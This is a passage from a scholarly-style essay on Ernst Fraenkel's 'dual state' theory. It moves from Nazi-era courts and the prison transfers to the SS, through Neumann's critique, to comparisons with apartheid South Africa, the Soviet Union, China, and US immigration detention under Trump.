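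*Letter from Hitler to Karl Brandt* (1939) reproduces the authorization, a single sentence on Hitler's own letterhead. It charged Bouhler and the physician Karl Brandt with extending the powers of certain doctors, so that they could grant incurable patients "a mercy death" after a careful diagnosis. The letter is dated 1 September 1939, but according to the introduction to *Signed Letter by Hitler Authorizing Euthanasia Killings*, Hitler signed it only in October and backdated it to the start of the war. A handwritten note by Gürtner, the minister of justice, records that Bouhler gave it to him on 27 August 1940, seven weeks after a local judge had asked what the law was.

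As legislation, the letter was very weak. It was unpublished and did not mention the law on homicide. Gürtner must have known that it departed from the regime's own legal plans. Gruchmann (1972) recounts in *Euthanasie und Justiz im Dritten Reich* that Gürtner had edited the 1935 report of the official commission on criminal law, which declared that legalising the destruction of "life unworthy of life" was out of the question. A judge as strict about form as Oegg could have rejected the letter on these grounds alone. But it undoubtedly came from the highest authority in the country, and that was enough for Gürtner. Kreyssig told Gruchmann in 1969 that Gürtner had told him he could not remain a judge if he did not recognise the Führer's will as a source of law.

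A few days later Kreyssig told the ministry that his conscience would not let him withdraw the ban, and asked to retire. He went on leave in December and never sat as a judge again.

Kreyssig's demand for proper authority led Freisler to name the man responsible and Gürtner to show the basis for the killings. The ban on transfers must also have caused trouble, since the governor protested. Yet *Jurists*, a text on the website of the memorial to the murdered patients, concludes that all his steps were "to no avail". It also describes Ferdinand Eypeltauer, the chief prosecutor in Linz, who opened an investigation in 1940 after hearing from the family of a man killed at Hartheim. In 1941 he received an order to stop.

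Asking for the legal basis could delay and embarrass officials who had none to offer. Once Gürtner could answer with a letter signed by Hitler, a judge who cared only about the source of the order would have had to accept it. Kreyssig could keep refusing because he also objected to what the letter permitted.

Hitler retired Kreyssig in 1942 on a full pension, and nobody troubled him after that. To explain this leniency, Gruchmann points to Kreyssig's excellent record and to the ministry's conservative leaders, who tended to protect officials they considered patriotic and honourable. Kreyssig also owned a farm and could afford to lose his post. He had accused one of Hitler's closest aides of murder, yet he fared far better than Fraenkel's Jewish client, who went to prison for muttering a remark about a photograph. His case is weak evidence of what other judges could have risked, and Gruchmann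 counts him among the few justice officials who demonstrably gave up their posts for moral reasons.

The ministry was more worried about publicity. During the proceedings to retire him, Kreyssig said he had seen so much unpunished wrong that he would never again trust human morality to guarantee the law. An official recommended leaving this remark out of the charges so that nobody would start discussing "certain events" in the Brandenburg district.

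## What archives and later historians show

Franz Neumann, Fraenkel's former law partner, read the manuscript of *The Dual State* before publication, and Fraenkel thanked him in the preface. Neumann later rejected the book's central claim. His own account of the regime, *Behemoth*, appeared in 1942 and in an enlarged edition in 1944. He thought Nazi Germany only looked like a strong state, and he took his title from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used the monster Leviathan as an image of the strong state and Behemoth as an image of lawlessness.

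### Neumann on law and big business

Fraenkel held that real law survived in business, but Neumann replied that it had disappeared there too. The political scientist William Scheuerman compares their positions in *Trump 2.0 as ‘Dual State’?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Both men were socialists who drew on Max Weber, Karl Marx and the Austrian jurist Karl Renner, and both regarded the Nazi economy as monopoly capitalism. They also agreed that the rule of law depends on general rules, which apply to everyone in the same position.

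Fraenkel and Neumann disagreed about whether capitalism still needed such rules. Fraenkel kept to Weber's view that it did. Neumann thought this had been true only while many firms of roughly equal size competed, because general laws kept the competition equal. Once a few giant firms dominated an industry, the state had to deal with each of them individually. A law for all producers above a certain size might then cover a single company, which would effectively make it a decree. Neumann observed that large capitalists often preferred individual decrees. In Fraenkel's terms, these decrees would be measures, so if Neumann was right, the prerogative state had already absorbed the economy.

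Fraenkel's court cases count against Neumann's claim in this sweeping form. In 1936 and 1937 judges enforced an old contract against a municipality and protected a landowner from a district official. But most of the parties in those cases were small: a parish, a sheep owner, a maker of cheap alarm clocks, the manager of one shop. The published judgments are poor evidence about steel or chemical combines, which could presumably settle matters with a ministry without going to court. Neumann seems to have been wrong about ordinary commerce, but he may have been right about the largest firms.

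### Prisons and camps

Both men wrote without access to the regime's files. Later historians could read prison records, ministry statistics and testimony from post-war investigations, and their findings on criminal justice are a more serious problem for Fraenkel than Neumann's argument. Wachsmann (2004), in *Hitler's prisons*, described a system of "legal terror" that ordinary judicial and prison officials built and operated. Evans (2007) went further, arguing in the lecture *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany* that the principal instrument of terror was the law rather than the concentration camp. In Fraenkel's terms, Evans said, that instrument was the normative state rather than the prerogative state.

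During 1933 the police held perhaps 100,000 people in protective custody, but by 1935 they had released nearly all of them. According to Birkbeck's online history of the camps, some Nazi leaders wanted the camps to disappear because they thought regular courts and prisons were enough to defend the dictatorship. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the political police, wanted a permanent system that bypassed the courts, and Hitler backed him.

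State prisons held more people than the camps until well into the war. *Annihilation through Labor* (Wachsmann 1999) gives further figures, as do the Dublin Review of Books and The New York Review of Books in their reviews of Wachsmann's later book on the camps.

| Date | State prisons | SS concentration camps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | About 100,000 | Fewer than 4,000 | Dublin Review of Books; Evans |
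| 1939 | Just over 100,000 (early in the year) | About 21,400 (eve of the war) | Wachsmann; The New York Review of Books |
| 1942 | 190,250 (September) | About 115,000 (December) | Wachsmann; Birkbeck |

These totals overstate Evans's case, since most people in state prisons were there for ordinary crimes. Political prisoners make a better comparison. In 1935 the state prisons held 23,000 of them, more than five times the entire camp population. The courts convicted 5,255 people of high treason in 1937 alone. By the beginning of 1939 the number of political offenders in the prisons had fallen by more than half but was still far higher than the number in the camps.

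New statutes let judges punish dissent under written law. A law of April 1933 made planning to change the constitution by force punishable by death, and "planning" included printing and distributing leaflets. Another law punished "malicious gossip", which covered rumours about the regime and rude remarks about its leaders, so a judge who sent a man to prison for a joke about Hitler was applying a statute.

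Fraenkel could reply that he had counted the special courts and the People's Court among the creations of the prerogative state. He could also object that Evans divides the two states by institution, with the SS on one side and the old state apparatus on the other, which Fraenkel had refused to do. But assigning the political courts to the prerogative state does not solve the problem, because they held trials under published statutes and sent people to prison for fixed terms, which is close to what Fraenkel said the normative state did. If they belonged to the prerogative state because their purpose was political, the distinction between rules and measures no longer separates the two states.

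Evans seems right that the normative state was not mild, but Fraenkel's theory requires only that it was predictable. A Communist who printed leaflets in 1935 could predict fairly well what a court would do to him.

The prison files also bear on the tactics of Fraenkel and his fellow defence lawyers, who steered clients towards prison because a prison term had an end date. Wachsmann found that most prison governors willingly told the police when certain prisoners were due for release. By 1938 they were reporting various political prisoners, all Sinti and Roma, all Jehovah's Witnesses and everyone convicted of "race defilement". The police then decided whether to take each person to a camp. Prison was therefore less separate from the camps than the lawyers hoped, but this does not prove their tactic wrong, since the police could arrest an acquitted man just as easily and much sooner.

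### How the police corrected sentences

Fraenkel had found little official evidence of the police overruling courts, but there is much more for the war years. From late 1939, if Hitler thought a court had been too lenient, he could order the SS to kill the offender. "Correcting" a sentence in this way required no appeal or second trial. The camps served as execution sites, and Birkbeck notes that Hitler himself condemned some of the people who died there without a regular trial. Hitler dismissed legal officials' objections.

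The courts became much harsher in the same years, passing 139 death sentences in 1939 and 4,457 in 1942. Part of the increase came from new legislation, such as an amendment of September 1941 that extended the death penalty to "dangerous habitual criminals" if protecting the community or just expiation required it. Judges also knew Hitler's opinion of them, because he attacked the judiciary in a Reichstag speech in April 1942. It is impossible to tell from the figures which judges were following the new laws, which wanted to please Hitler and which agreed with him.

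In August 1942 Hitler appointed Otto-Georg Thierack, president of the People's Court, as minister of justice. In *Third Reich's other houses of horror brutalised 'incorrigible' criminals* (2005), a review of Wachsmann's book for Times Higher Education, the historian Richard Bessel points out that Hitler expressly authorised Thierack to "disregard existing law". On the day of the appointment Hitler complained to him that the bravest Germans were dying at the front while criminals sat safely in prison. If this went on for years, he said, the balance of the nation would shift and there would be another revolution like that of 1918.

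Thierack treated the complaint as an order. On 18 September he met Himmler and agreed to hand "asocial" prisoners over to the SS for "annihilation through labour". Hitler approved the plan within days. On 29 September Thierack explained it to the chief state prosecutors, who supervised the prison governors. Courts had sentenced all of these prisoners to imprisonment, not to death. Hitler had previously ordered such sentences overridden case by case, and the agreement now overrode them for thousands of people at once.

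### Whom the ministry handed over

Part of the programme selected prisoners by category, without examining individual cases. The ministry gave up all Jews, Sinti and Roma, Russians and Ukrainians in the state prisons, and all Poles sentenced to more than three years. It also gave up most prisoners in "security confinement", indefinite detention that judges could impose on repeat offenders under a law of November 1933. By 24 April 1943 it had reported 16,830 people to the police under these rules, including 8,813 prisoners sentenced to security confinement, 6,242 Poles and 1,078 Jews.

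People in security confinement had mostly been convicted of small thefts, though Nazi officials described them as violent and dangerous. Richard F., an unskilled labourer born in 1906, had stolen a garden hose in 1937 and some chickens and rabbits early in the war. He expected a death sentence and tried to kill himself before his trial. The judge took his poverty into account and gave him fifteen years in a penitentiary, with security confinement to follow. In November 1942 the authorities transferred him to the Mauthausen concentration camp, and he died three weeks later.

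The ministry examined other prisoners one by one. A commission visited the prisons to decide about Germans and Czechs with penitentiary sentences of more than eight years, and about the few people in security confinement whom the governors thought "reformable". Its members read the files, usually spoke to the prisoner, and recorded their verdict on red paper for "asocial", green for "reformable" and white for "unclear". One of them complained after the war that he had to work out for himself what "asocial" meant.

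Hermann Brill, a former senior official in the Thuringian interior ministry, was serving twelve years for high treason when a member of the commission interviewed him in May 1943. The conversation was rather polite and lasted more than half an hour. When asked, Brill said he still held his political convictions. In December the Justice Ministry handed him over as "asocial". He survived Buchenwald and later described the interview.

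In the 1930s, some judges imposed long prison sentences to keep defendants out of the camps. Because of the eight-year limit, by late 1942 even a ten-year sentence imposed for that reason put a German prisoner on the commission's list.

The ministry handed over more than 20,000 people in all, and Wachsmann conservatively estimates that about two-thirds of them died in the camps. In his summary of *Hitler's Prisons*, he estimates that another 20,000 people died inside the local prisons from hunger, forced labour, punishment and violence.

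The prison governors had some choice in this, because they decided which prisoners sentenced to security confinement might be "reformable" and so would go before the commission instead of straight to the police. Of about 14,000 such prisoners, they put forward 593. They could also claim skilled workers as irreplaceable, but Wachsmann knows of only one governor who used this to save lives, and he did so only for political prisoners.

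Many prison governors were glad to be rid of prisoners who were too old or ill to work or who made trouble. In 1943 the chief state prosecutor in Katowice asked the ministry to speed up the transfer to the SS of a prisoner named Max M. because he "constantly writes petitions and complaints". An official in Berlin promised to see to it, but what happened to Max M. is unknown. Petitions and complaints were the regular channel for a prisoner with a grievance, and the prosecutor cited Max M.'s use of them as a reason to send him to the SS.

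### Special law and its spread

In her 1981 study *"Fremdvölkische" im Dritten Reich*, the legal historian Diemut Majer used the term "special law" for the separate, worse set of rules applied to people whom the regime did not count as members of the German ethnic community. The regime developed such rules against Jews and extended them to Poles and others during the war.

The prison files show how far special law went. In April 1942 the ministry told prosecutors to interrupt a Jewish prisoner's sentence whenever the Gestapo asked for him. The same applied to Jews awaiting trial, unless the authorities expected a death sentence. In September Thierack and Himmler agreed that ordinary courts should no longer try Jews, Poles, Sinti and Roma, Russians or Ukrainians. The SS would deal with them, except for Poles registered as ethnic Germans. Thierack wrote to Martin Bormann, the head of the party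 chancellery, that the courts could contribute only "on a small scale" to exterminating these groups and that the police would get better results.

The ministry applied the same thinking to more and more Germans. Early in 1943 it began to look for "asocials" among prisoners with sentences of less than eight years. The agreement with Himmler did not cover these prisoners, so the ministry decided to keep them in its own prisons until their terms ended and send them to those with the most dangerous work, such as packing explosives at Siegburg or mining potash in Alsace. The head of the commission, Karl Engert, said that those who were not fully fit would "probably perish after a short while". By late 1944 the ministry was also considering how to get rid of disabled prisoners, whatever their offence or sentence.

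Officials were still observing a boundary here, since they kept to the terms of an agreement between a ministry and the SS, but it gave the prisoners no protection. The case also casts doubt on any account in which Germans outside the persecuted minorities could rely on the normative state, because a German thief could rely on it only until an official decided that he was asocial.

### Does the theory fit the war?

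Wachsmann concludes that historians have separated the "normative" judicial service from the "prerogative" SS state too sharply. For prisoners whom officials classed as alien to the community, he writes, the normative state "was no more than a myth". He names Lothar Gruchmann as the main historian to use Fraenkel's model, and argues that such accounts exaggerate the rivalry between courts and police. The files record a good deal of cooperation between the two. Kurt Giese, an official from Hitler's private chancellery, joined the justice ministry's commission and helped to select political prisoners.

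This criticism applies less to Fraenkel. His book stops at the outbreak of war, and he had already written that Jews were outside the normative state. He held that the normative state would end once judges and officials themselves set statutes aside for the sake of Nazi principles, and this test fits 1942 rather well. Thierack had permission to set statutes aside in this way, and the governors wrote off about 95 per cent of their prisoners in security confinement without much pressure. By Fraenkel's standard, the normative state had largely ceased to exist in the prisons by the end of 1942. Research on prisons cannot show whether a court would still enforce a lease or a contract in 1943.

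In *ad Ernst Fraenkel* by Brünneck, Dreier and Wildt (2021), Alexander von Brünneck defends the model as one that many studies have found plausible. He adds that the principles of the prerogative state prevailed in cases of doubt. That fairly describes the 1930s, but it assumes that legal and prerogative principles conflicted, which they often did not in the wartime prisons.

In an essay in the same volume, Horst Dreier asks what exactly is double about the dual state. Meierhenrich built on Dreier's work by distinguishing between overriding a court, reducing its powers and deciding cases politically. This distinction fits the wartime evidence better than a single line between two states. When Hitler had a man shot after a lenient verdict, he overrode the court. The agreement of September 1942 reduced the courts' powers by removing whole groups of defendants from them. The governors who sorted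 their own prisoners were making political decisions inside an ordinary office. Only the first of these situations has a court on one side and the police on the other.

### The clean state as an excuse

After 1945, the picture of two separate states suited the people who had run the courts and prisons. Histories by Hubert Schorn (1959) and Hermann Weinkauff (1968) portrayed the judiciary as having rejected or even resisted the regime. A former senior prison official wrote in 1962 that the prisons had "nothing to do with the concentration camps". Such claims were harder to check because senior justice ministry officials had ordered most files on the transfer of prisoners to the camps to be pulped before the end of the war.

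Postwar courts did not examine the officials' accounts very closely. The prosecutors at Nuremberg dropped the case against Engert because of his supposed ill health. In 1952 a court in Wiesbaden tried other leading officials and convicted none of them, since they said they had not known that prisoners were dying in the camps. Prison governors used the same defence successfully. Yet Thierack had told the chief prosecutors openly that the prisoners were to die, and the first prisoners sent were mostly too old, ill or disabled to be useful as workers. In 1943 the governor of the Untermaßfeld penitentiary learned that 14 of the 23 prisoners he had sent away in April had died within three weeks of reaching Buchenwald, and the prison's officials asked only for the return of the clothes.

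At least 33 of the 119 prison governors in office in West Germany after 1953 had been governors under Hitler. Bessel adds that most Nazi-era judges were back at work by 1949. Franz Schlegelberger, who had run the justice ministry before Thierack, served five years of a life sentence and then drew a generous pension.

Fraenkel's book can hardly have caused any of this, since it did not appear in German until 1974, long after Schorn and Weinkauff had made their case. His definitions did not excuse anyone either, because the same official could serve both states. But the term "normative state" sounds like a compliment, and Gruchmann's use of the model suggests that readers can easily mistake two ways of deciding a case for two sets of institutions.

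In *The remnants of the Rechtsstaat* (2018), Meierhenrich uses Fraenkel to argue against another post-war view, that Nazi Germany had simply been lawless. That view was almost as convenient for lawyers, because they could hardly be blamed for law that did not exist. According to Smeltzer's *Book Review*, the book describes how jurists took over key concepts of German law and reworked them to support the regime's actions. On this account, the law that survived was real law, as Fraenkel had maintained against Neumann, and the lawyers were responsible for what they did with it.

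Robert Hecker, a ministry official who had been a prison administrator before 1933, ran the transfers by category from day to day. He had joined the party but was above all a bureaucrat who knew procedure well. When the prisons sent in their lists, he checked that each prisoner met the formal criteria and then passed the lists to the police.

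## Comparison with other states

Fraenkel subtitled his book "A Contribution to the Theory of Dictatorship", so he presumably expected it to apply outside Germany. Scholars have since used the model for Fascist Italy, the Soviet Union, apartheid South Africa, Israel, Turkey, Lebanon, Russia, China and the United States. These countries differ in where the line between law and discretion runs and in who controls it, although a model that fits so many countries may not explain much about any of them. Some have also moved back towards law, which Fraenkel never saw happen in Germany.

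### South Africa under apartheid

In South Africa, statutes drew the line between regular law and arbitrary power by race. Dyzenhaus (2021) therefore argues in *Legal Theory and the Politics of Legal Space* that it was not a dual state. All South Africans lived under the same general law, but Parliament made vast exceptions to it for the black majority. Equality before the law survived as an abstract ideal that lawyers could sometimes use. Dyzenhaus calls this an "Apartheid State" and places it on a "continuum of legality". Fraenkel's dual state lies beyond the end of this continuum, because only the regime's convenience held its two halves together. Dyzenhaus equates the prerogative state with the Nazi party, which Fraenkel refused to do, but the argument does not depend on this.

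Two South African rulings illustrate the difference. In the Komani case of 1980, the Appellate Division, then the country's highest court, held that a black man entitled to live in an urban area could have his wife live with him. In the Rikhoto case of 1983, it held that workers who had to return to the countryside every year and sign a new contract had still been continuously employed, and so had a right to live in the area where they worked. In practice they could live only in a township, a segregated settlement on the edge of a white city. The judges presented both decisions as routine readings of a statute, but the rulings changed many people's lives and undermined the official fiction that black workers were temporary visitors from their own "homelands".

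In South Africa, Parliament controlled the line between legal rule and arbitrary power, and the government worked to keep it that way. In the 1950s, the Mail & Guardian recounts, the court set aside a statute that removed "coloured" voters from the electoral roll, and the government pushed through a law that let Parliament review any such decision. The court struck down this law too. The government eventually got its way by appointing more judges and enlarging the Senate, whereas Werner Best of the Gestapo would have ignored the ruling.

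The security laws fit Dyzenhaus's category less well. The Terrorism Act of 1967 let the police hold suspects indefinitely for interrogation and barred the courts from ordering their release. This was very similar to protective custody. Dyzenhaus concedes that some apartheid laws came close to creating "pockets of lawlessness".

Meierhenrich (2008), in *The legacies of law*, used South Africa to argue that legal norms and institutions, even illiberal ones, affect how a country becomes democratic. Under certain conditions, a shared legal background can make the transition less uncertain for the opposing sides. On this account, the habit of settling disputes by legal argument outlived apartheid and made it easier for the two sides to trust a negotiated settlement in the 1990s. This is plausible, but sanctions, mass protest and the end of the Cold War were also pushing the government to negotiate,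 and one country's history is not enough to separate these causes. In his 2018 book, Meierhenrich compared South Africa with Chile, Russia, Syria and China to ask when dual states persist, become democracies or give way to rule by force alone.

### The Soviet return to rules, and Russia

The Soviet Union moved in the opposite direction from Fraenkel's Germany. Even under Stalin, ordinary courts worked alongside the terror. *Soviet Criminal Justice and the Great Terror* cites the legal scholar Harold Berman, who found a "surprising degree of official compartmentalization" between the two. Berman thought the regime kept them apart because it wanted law to support a stable and conservative social order.

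According to Wildt, the historian Stefan Plaggenborg reversed Fraenkel's question and asked how a Soviet normative state could develop in the late 1950s out of the lawlessness of the civil war and Stalin's rule by measures. Rebitschek, in *Socialist Legality after Stalin*, finds part of the answer in the procuracy, the state prosecution service. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev and the other new leaders let prosecutors bring cases against low-ranking policemen and labour camp officials, under the slogan of "socialist legality". In the Molotov region, prosecutors acted against abusive and careless policemen while investigating ordinary crime at least as well as before.

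It is less clear why the leaders wanted this. In *Experiment Moderne*, a review of Plaggenborg's book, Häfner objects that Plaggenborg attributes Soviet violence to the population's readiness for it and then cannot explain why the violence stopped. Häfner points out that it was Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, who opened the camps after Stalin's death. This suggests that the change came from above. The leaders could still make exceptions. In 1961 Khrushchev had the currency dealer Yan Rokotov retried until a court sentenced him to death, a penalty the government had introduced for his offense after his arrest. The Soviet case shows that rulers can restore a normative state and still keep the power to remove individual cases from it.

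The political scientist Richard Sakwa (2010) described post-communist Russia as a stalemate between a constitutional state and an "administrative regime". The constitutional state included parliament, parties and elections as well as law. The regime, the ruling group around the Kremlin, undermined the courts and electoral competition without openly rejecting the constitution. The leadership therefore controlled the boundary between the two, which separated anything that could threaten its hold on power from other matters. Sakwa's *Can Putinism solve its contradictions?* (2013) still discussed how the constitutional state might reassert itself.

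This hope has not come true. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about the army, and courts have sent critics to prison for years. These courts apply a published statute, as German judges did when they punished "malicious gossip". Sakwa also used Fraenkel's term differently. His normative state included free elections and rival parties, which Fraenkel's did not, so the stalemate he described was partly a contest between democracy and its opponents.

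### China's two kinds of detention

In China, the political sensitivity of a case determines whether it goes through regular legal channels or is subject to arbitrary power, and the Communist Party decides which cases are sensitive. In *The Power to Detain in a Dual State Structure* (2019), the legal scholar Fu Hualing shows that detention law has moved toward both regular legal process and arbitrary power at the same time.

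In ordinary cases the police have lost power. China's constitution forbids only "unlawful" detention, and since the early 2000s the Law on Legislation has let only the national legislature make detention lawful. The police had long locked up minor offenders under executive orders alone, and critics could now argue that these orders were invalid. In 2003, after a young migrant named Sun Zhigang died from abuse in custody, the government cancelled the order that let police detain vagrants and send them back to their home towns. In 2013 it abolished "re-education through labour", under which the police could imprison people for up to three years without a trial. Foreign and domestic pressure played a part, but Fu considers the camps' unlawfulness under China's own rules the point that united the criticisms.

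The Chinese Communist Party used legislation to tighten its control over sensitive cases. The criminal procedure code of 1979 effectively limited police detention to three days, but the police ignored the limit. Security police later held dissidents at secret locations for up to six months by misusing a rule about supervising suspects at home. In 2012 the legislature legalized this practice for cases of terrorism, national security and major corruption.

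The Chinese Communist Party's internal discipline inspectors used to detain party members without any legal authority, a practice called *shuanggui*. A 2018 law gave the inspectors an additional state title, the National Supervision Commission, and renamed their detention power *liuzhi*. Detainees were held in the same buildings, with the same guards and more or less the same interrogators. They still could not see a lawyer, and no court was involved until the party had finished its investigation.

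A statute authorizes *liuzhi*, whereas none authorized *shuanggui*, but this made almost no difference to detainees. Critics of the labour camps had won largely because the camps had no statutory basis. Once the party provided one for secret detention, the same argument no longer worked. Fu compares the new law to a trapdoor because its main function is to let officials lawfully act outside the legal system. The use of a detailed statute also distinguishes China from Fraenkel's Germany, where the Gestapo relied on one short decree.

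### The United States before 2025

The political theorist Judith Shklar admired Fraenkel's book and thought it a good starting point for understanding the United States until the Civil War, "and in some ways thereafter". Slavery is the obvious reason. Dyzenhaus notes that a slave-owning society resembles a dual state, but with two differences: private owners hold the arbitrary power, and the law that grants this power can also limit or abolish it.

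In the United States before the Civil War, the line between legal protection and arbitrary power divided regions as well as people, because northern states had abolished slavery but the constitution obliged them to return people who had fled from the South. Abolitionist lawyers challenged these returns in northern courts and sometimes won. In 1850 southern politicians obtained a federal law that denied alleged fugitives a jury, forbade them to testify in their own defence, and took away habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. Northern states responded by passing laws to secure jury trials. No one had undisputed power to decide whom the law protected until the war settled the matter.

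Wildt gives a recent example, the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the government began holding terrorism suspects in 2002. He describes it as an attempt to create a sector outside the constitutional order, governed by measures alone. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the prisoners could use habeas corpus. Some won release this way, but the government held others without trial for many years.

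### The argument about Trump's second term

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, brought Fraenkel's term into American political debate in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In his Atlantic article *America Is Watching the Rise of a Dual State*, he argued that the administration was trying to "cleave off a domain in which the law does not apply", while business leaders could still rely on the courts. Lithwick, interviewing Huq in *The Way Trump’s America Most Closely Resembles 1930s Germany*, observed that contracts, divorces and parking fines were handled as usual for most Americans.

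Three months later the dispute reached the Supreme Court. In *Trump v. CASA*, the majority held that a single federal judge could not normally block a government policy for the whole country. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited Fraenkel's book in her dissent, fearing that the government could keep applying an unlawful policy to everyone who had not sued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, did not discuss Fraenkel but rejected Jackson's argument as a whole. She argued that Congress had never given judges this power and that the rule of law also required judges to stay within their own limits. Jackson, she wrote, "decries an imperial Executive while embracing an imperial Judiciary".

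Writing in Verfassungsblog in May 2025, William Scheuerman called the Trump administration's conduct an unprecedented attack on the rule of law and saw much merit in applying Fraenkel's model to it. But he doubted that the model could show what was new, since American presidents had long had wide discretion over foreign affairs and immigration, and perhaps most semi-authoritarian states would fit the model.

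He also thought Huq had been too optimistic about business. Huq's article probably went to press before Trump used two emergency statutes from the 1970s to impose tariffs, which he then changed repeatedly. Owners kept their property rights but could not predict what using them would cost. Large firms lobbied for exemptions, which is closer to Neumann's picture of the Nazi economy than to Fraenkel's. This objection became somewhat weaker in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the main statute, a 1977 act on economic emergencies, did not authorise tariffs. The administration turned to a different trade law and the tariffs remained unpredictable, but a court had examined the president's claim to emergency power and rejected it.

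### Immigration detention

The case for calling the United States a dual state is strongest in immigration law. *What Constitution?* (Keyes 2026, SMU Law Review) argues that a dual state already exists there. American immigration courts belong to the Department of Justice, so their judges work for the executive. Keyes classes these courts and the enforcement agencies of the Department of Homeland Security as a prerogative state with unbounded power. The normative state consists of the independent federal courts, which hear constitutional challenges and habeas petitions. Keyes sees signs that the prerogative state is encroaching on the federal courts too, but finds that they have generally resisted so far.

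Keyes considers this resistance the fundamental difference from Nazi Germany, where the normative state functioned "in name only". That understates the role Fraenkel found for the normative state, since German courts ruled against the state broadcaster and the SA. Keyes also uses "prerogative state" more loosely than Fraenkel, who excluded agencies that a court could keep within limits, such as the currency control office. If a federal judge can order a detainee's release, the immigration authorities have more in common with that office than with the Gestapo.

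The administration mostly argues that it is applying the law. Its lawyers say that a 1996 statute treats people who entered the country without permission as applicants for admission, even if they have lived there for years, and requires the authorities to detain them without the option of release on bond (a financial guarantee). A federal appeals court in New Orleans accepted this reading in February 2026, but most judges have not. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy.

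On 1 October the Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute over Trump's policy of detaining migrants without bond, which affects tens of thousands of people, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*. Law360's *Justices To Review Trump's No-Bond Migrant Detention Policy* reports that the government wants to hold them until their immigration cases end. The dispute is about what a statute means, and both sides have put it before a court.

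Other government claims go further and dispute whether a court may consider a case at all. Scheuerman notes that in March 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said federal courts had no jurisdiction over the president's conduct of foreign affairs. That month immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University. The secretary of state had declared that his presence harmed American foreign policy. A district judge ordered Khalil's release, but in January 2026 an appeals court agreed with the government that the judge had no authority over the case and that Khalil had to go through the immigration courts first. Law360's *Khalil Asks Justices To Review His Right To Habeas* reports that on 19 October he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether district courts can hear constitutional challenges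 to immigration detention.

Under the government's argument in Khalil's case, an independent court could review the case only on appeal, after the immigration courts had finished. Section 7 of the Gestapo law ruled out such review permanently. The difference matters less to someone who has to wait in detention, perhaps for many months.

Another question is whether officials obey the rulings they lose. *Immigration Habeas Tracker* (Watt, 2026) documents government obstruction in habeas cases and how judges have responded. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that gave courts reason to stop presuming that the government acts properly. Judges normally extend this presumption to any official, so withdrawing it is a serious step. The collection is good evidence that some judges have lost trust in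 the government, but weaker evidence of how often the government disobeys, because nobody has a reason to record cases in which officials quietly complied.

### What would count against the label

Dyzenhaus argues that all actual states are hybrids. Every state treats some people as second-class citizens to some extent, and most will at some point try to create a space where officials can do as they like. If so, calling a country a dual state because it has such a space barely distinguishes it from other states, and the label needs a criterion that some states would not meet.

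The clearest test of a dual state is whether an independent court can examine the claim that a case lies outside ordinary law. In Dyzenhaus's version, a person subject to the law can ask "But, how can that be law for me?" and get an answer from someone other than the official who acted. The Prussian Supreme Administrative Court could still provide such an answer in 1934, but by March 1936 it no longer would. Chinese courts cannot provide one to a person in *liuzhi*. American courts have been providing such answers to many immigrants, which counts against calling the United States a dual state, though the Supreme Court could change this.

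A right to go to court is not enough to limit arbitrary power if the judges nearly always defer. Palestinians in the Israeli-occupied territories live under military law but can petition Israel's Supreme Court. Dyzenhaus calls this a "Parallel State", two legal orders that meet only at the Supreme Court. The court has imposed more procedural protections than the army wanted, and soldiers may not disobey standing orders, so this is not a prerogative state. But the court usually accepts what the army says about security, and Dyzenhaus thinks this gives a "veneer of legality" to a power that has few legal limits. The number of cases in which judges rejected a security claim would be a better measure of how far the court limits the army than the existence of the right to petition.

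Obedience to court rulings is harder to judge. Officials in most democracies sometimes delay complying after they lose a case, and a single act of defiance is not enough to show that a state is a dual state. The Gestapo, by contrast, had announced defiance as a policy. If a government loses a case on something it cares about, complies, and then asks the legislature for a new law, that is evidence against the label.

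It also matters whether officials can extend the zone of arbitrary power to new people and subjects by their own declaration. In Germany they could, and by 1937 a driving licence had become a political matter. South Africa's pass laws were cruel to millions of people, but an official could not apply them to a white shopkeeper he disliked. A state can therefore be extremely unjust without being a dual state, and people miss this distinction when they use the term to mean a very bad government.

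Wildt answers Fraenkel's pessimism by arguing that a democratically legitimate normative state can gradually bring zones of arbitrary power back under law. The cases partly support him. An independent court did this at Guantánamo, though slowly and incompletely. In China, lawyers and public outrage helped to close the labour camps, but only because the party agreed. The Soviet leaders acted on their own initiative, and in South Africa the change came with the end of the regime. None of these countries had an institution with both the power and the will to return every case to the courts, and only American judges could bring part of the zone back under law against the government's wishes.

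## Whether a regular source is enough to make an order law

In March 1936 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court refused to examine a magistrate's expulsion of a missionary. The magistrate held a regular office, and the court relied on a published statute. But the expulsion broke the law on freedom of movement, as the court itself had read it three months earlier. Legal philosophers argued about cases of this kind after the war, and their theories lead to different answers about whether the order was law.

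Legal positivists hold that whether something is law depends on its social source. *Legal Positivism* (Green, 2009) describes law on this view as whatever people have "posited", including what they have ordered, decided, practised or tolerated. Natural lawyers reply that an order must also meet some standard of reason or justice to count fully as law.

### Radbruch's limit on unjust statutes

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and a minister of justice in the early Weimar years, had largely been a positivist before 1933. He renounced the view in a 1946 essay, translated as *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (2006). He wrote that the Nazis had bound soldiers to themselves with the maxim "an order is an order" and lawyers with "a law is a law". Military law did not oblige soldiers to obey orders that served a crime, but German lawyers recognised no such exception, and Radbruch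 thought this had left them defenceless against criminal statutes.

Radbruch argued that power can explain why people have to comply with a statute but not why they ought to. A statute must have some value to create that obligation. Even a bad statute has some value because it lets people know where they stand, which Radbruch called legal certainty. He ranked certainty and justice above a statute's usefulness to the public. Certainty is also part of justice, since it is unjust to apply the law one way today and another way tomorrow. A judge who faces an unjust but properly enacted statute therefore has reasons of justice both for applying it and for refusing to.

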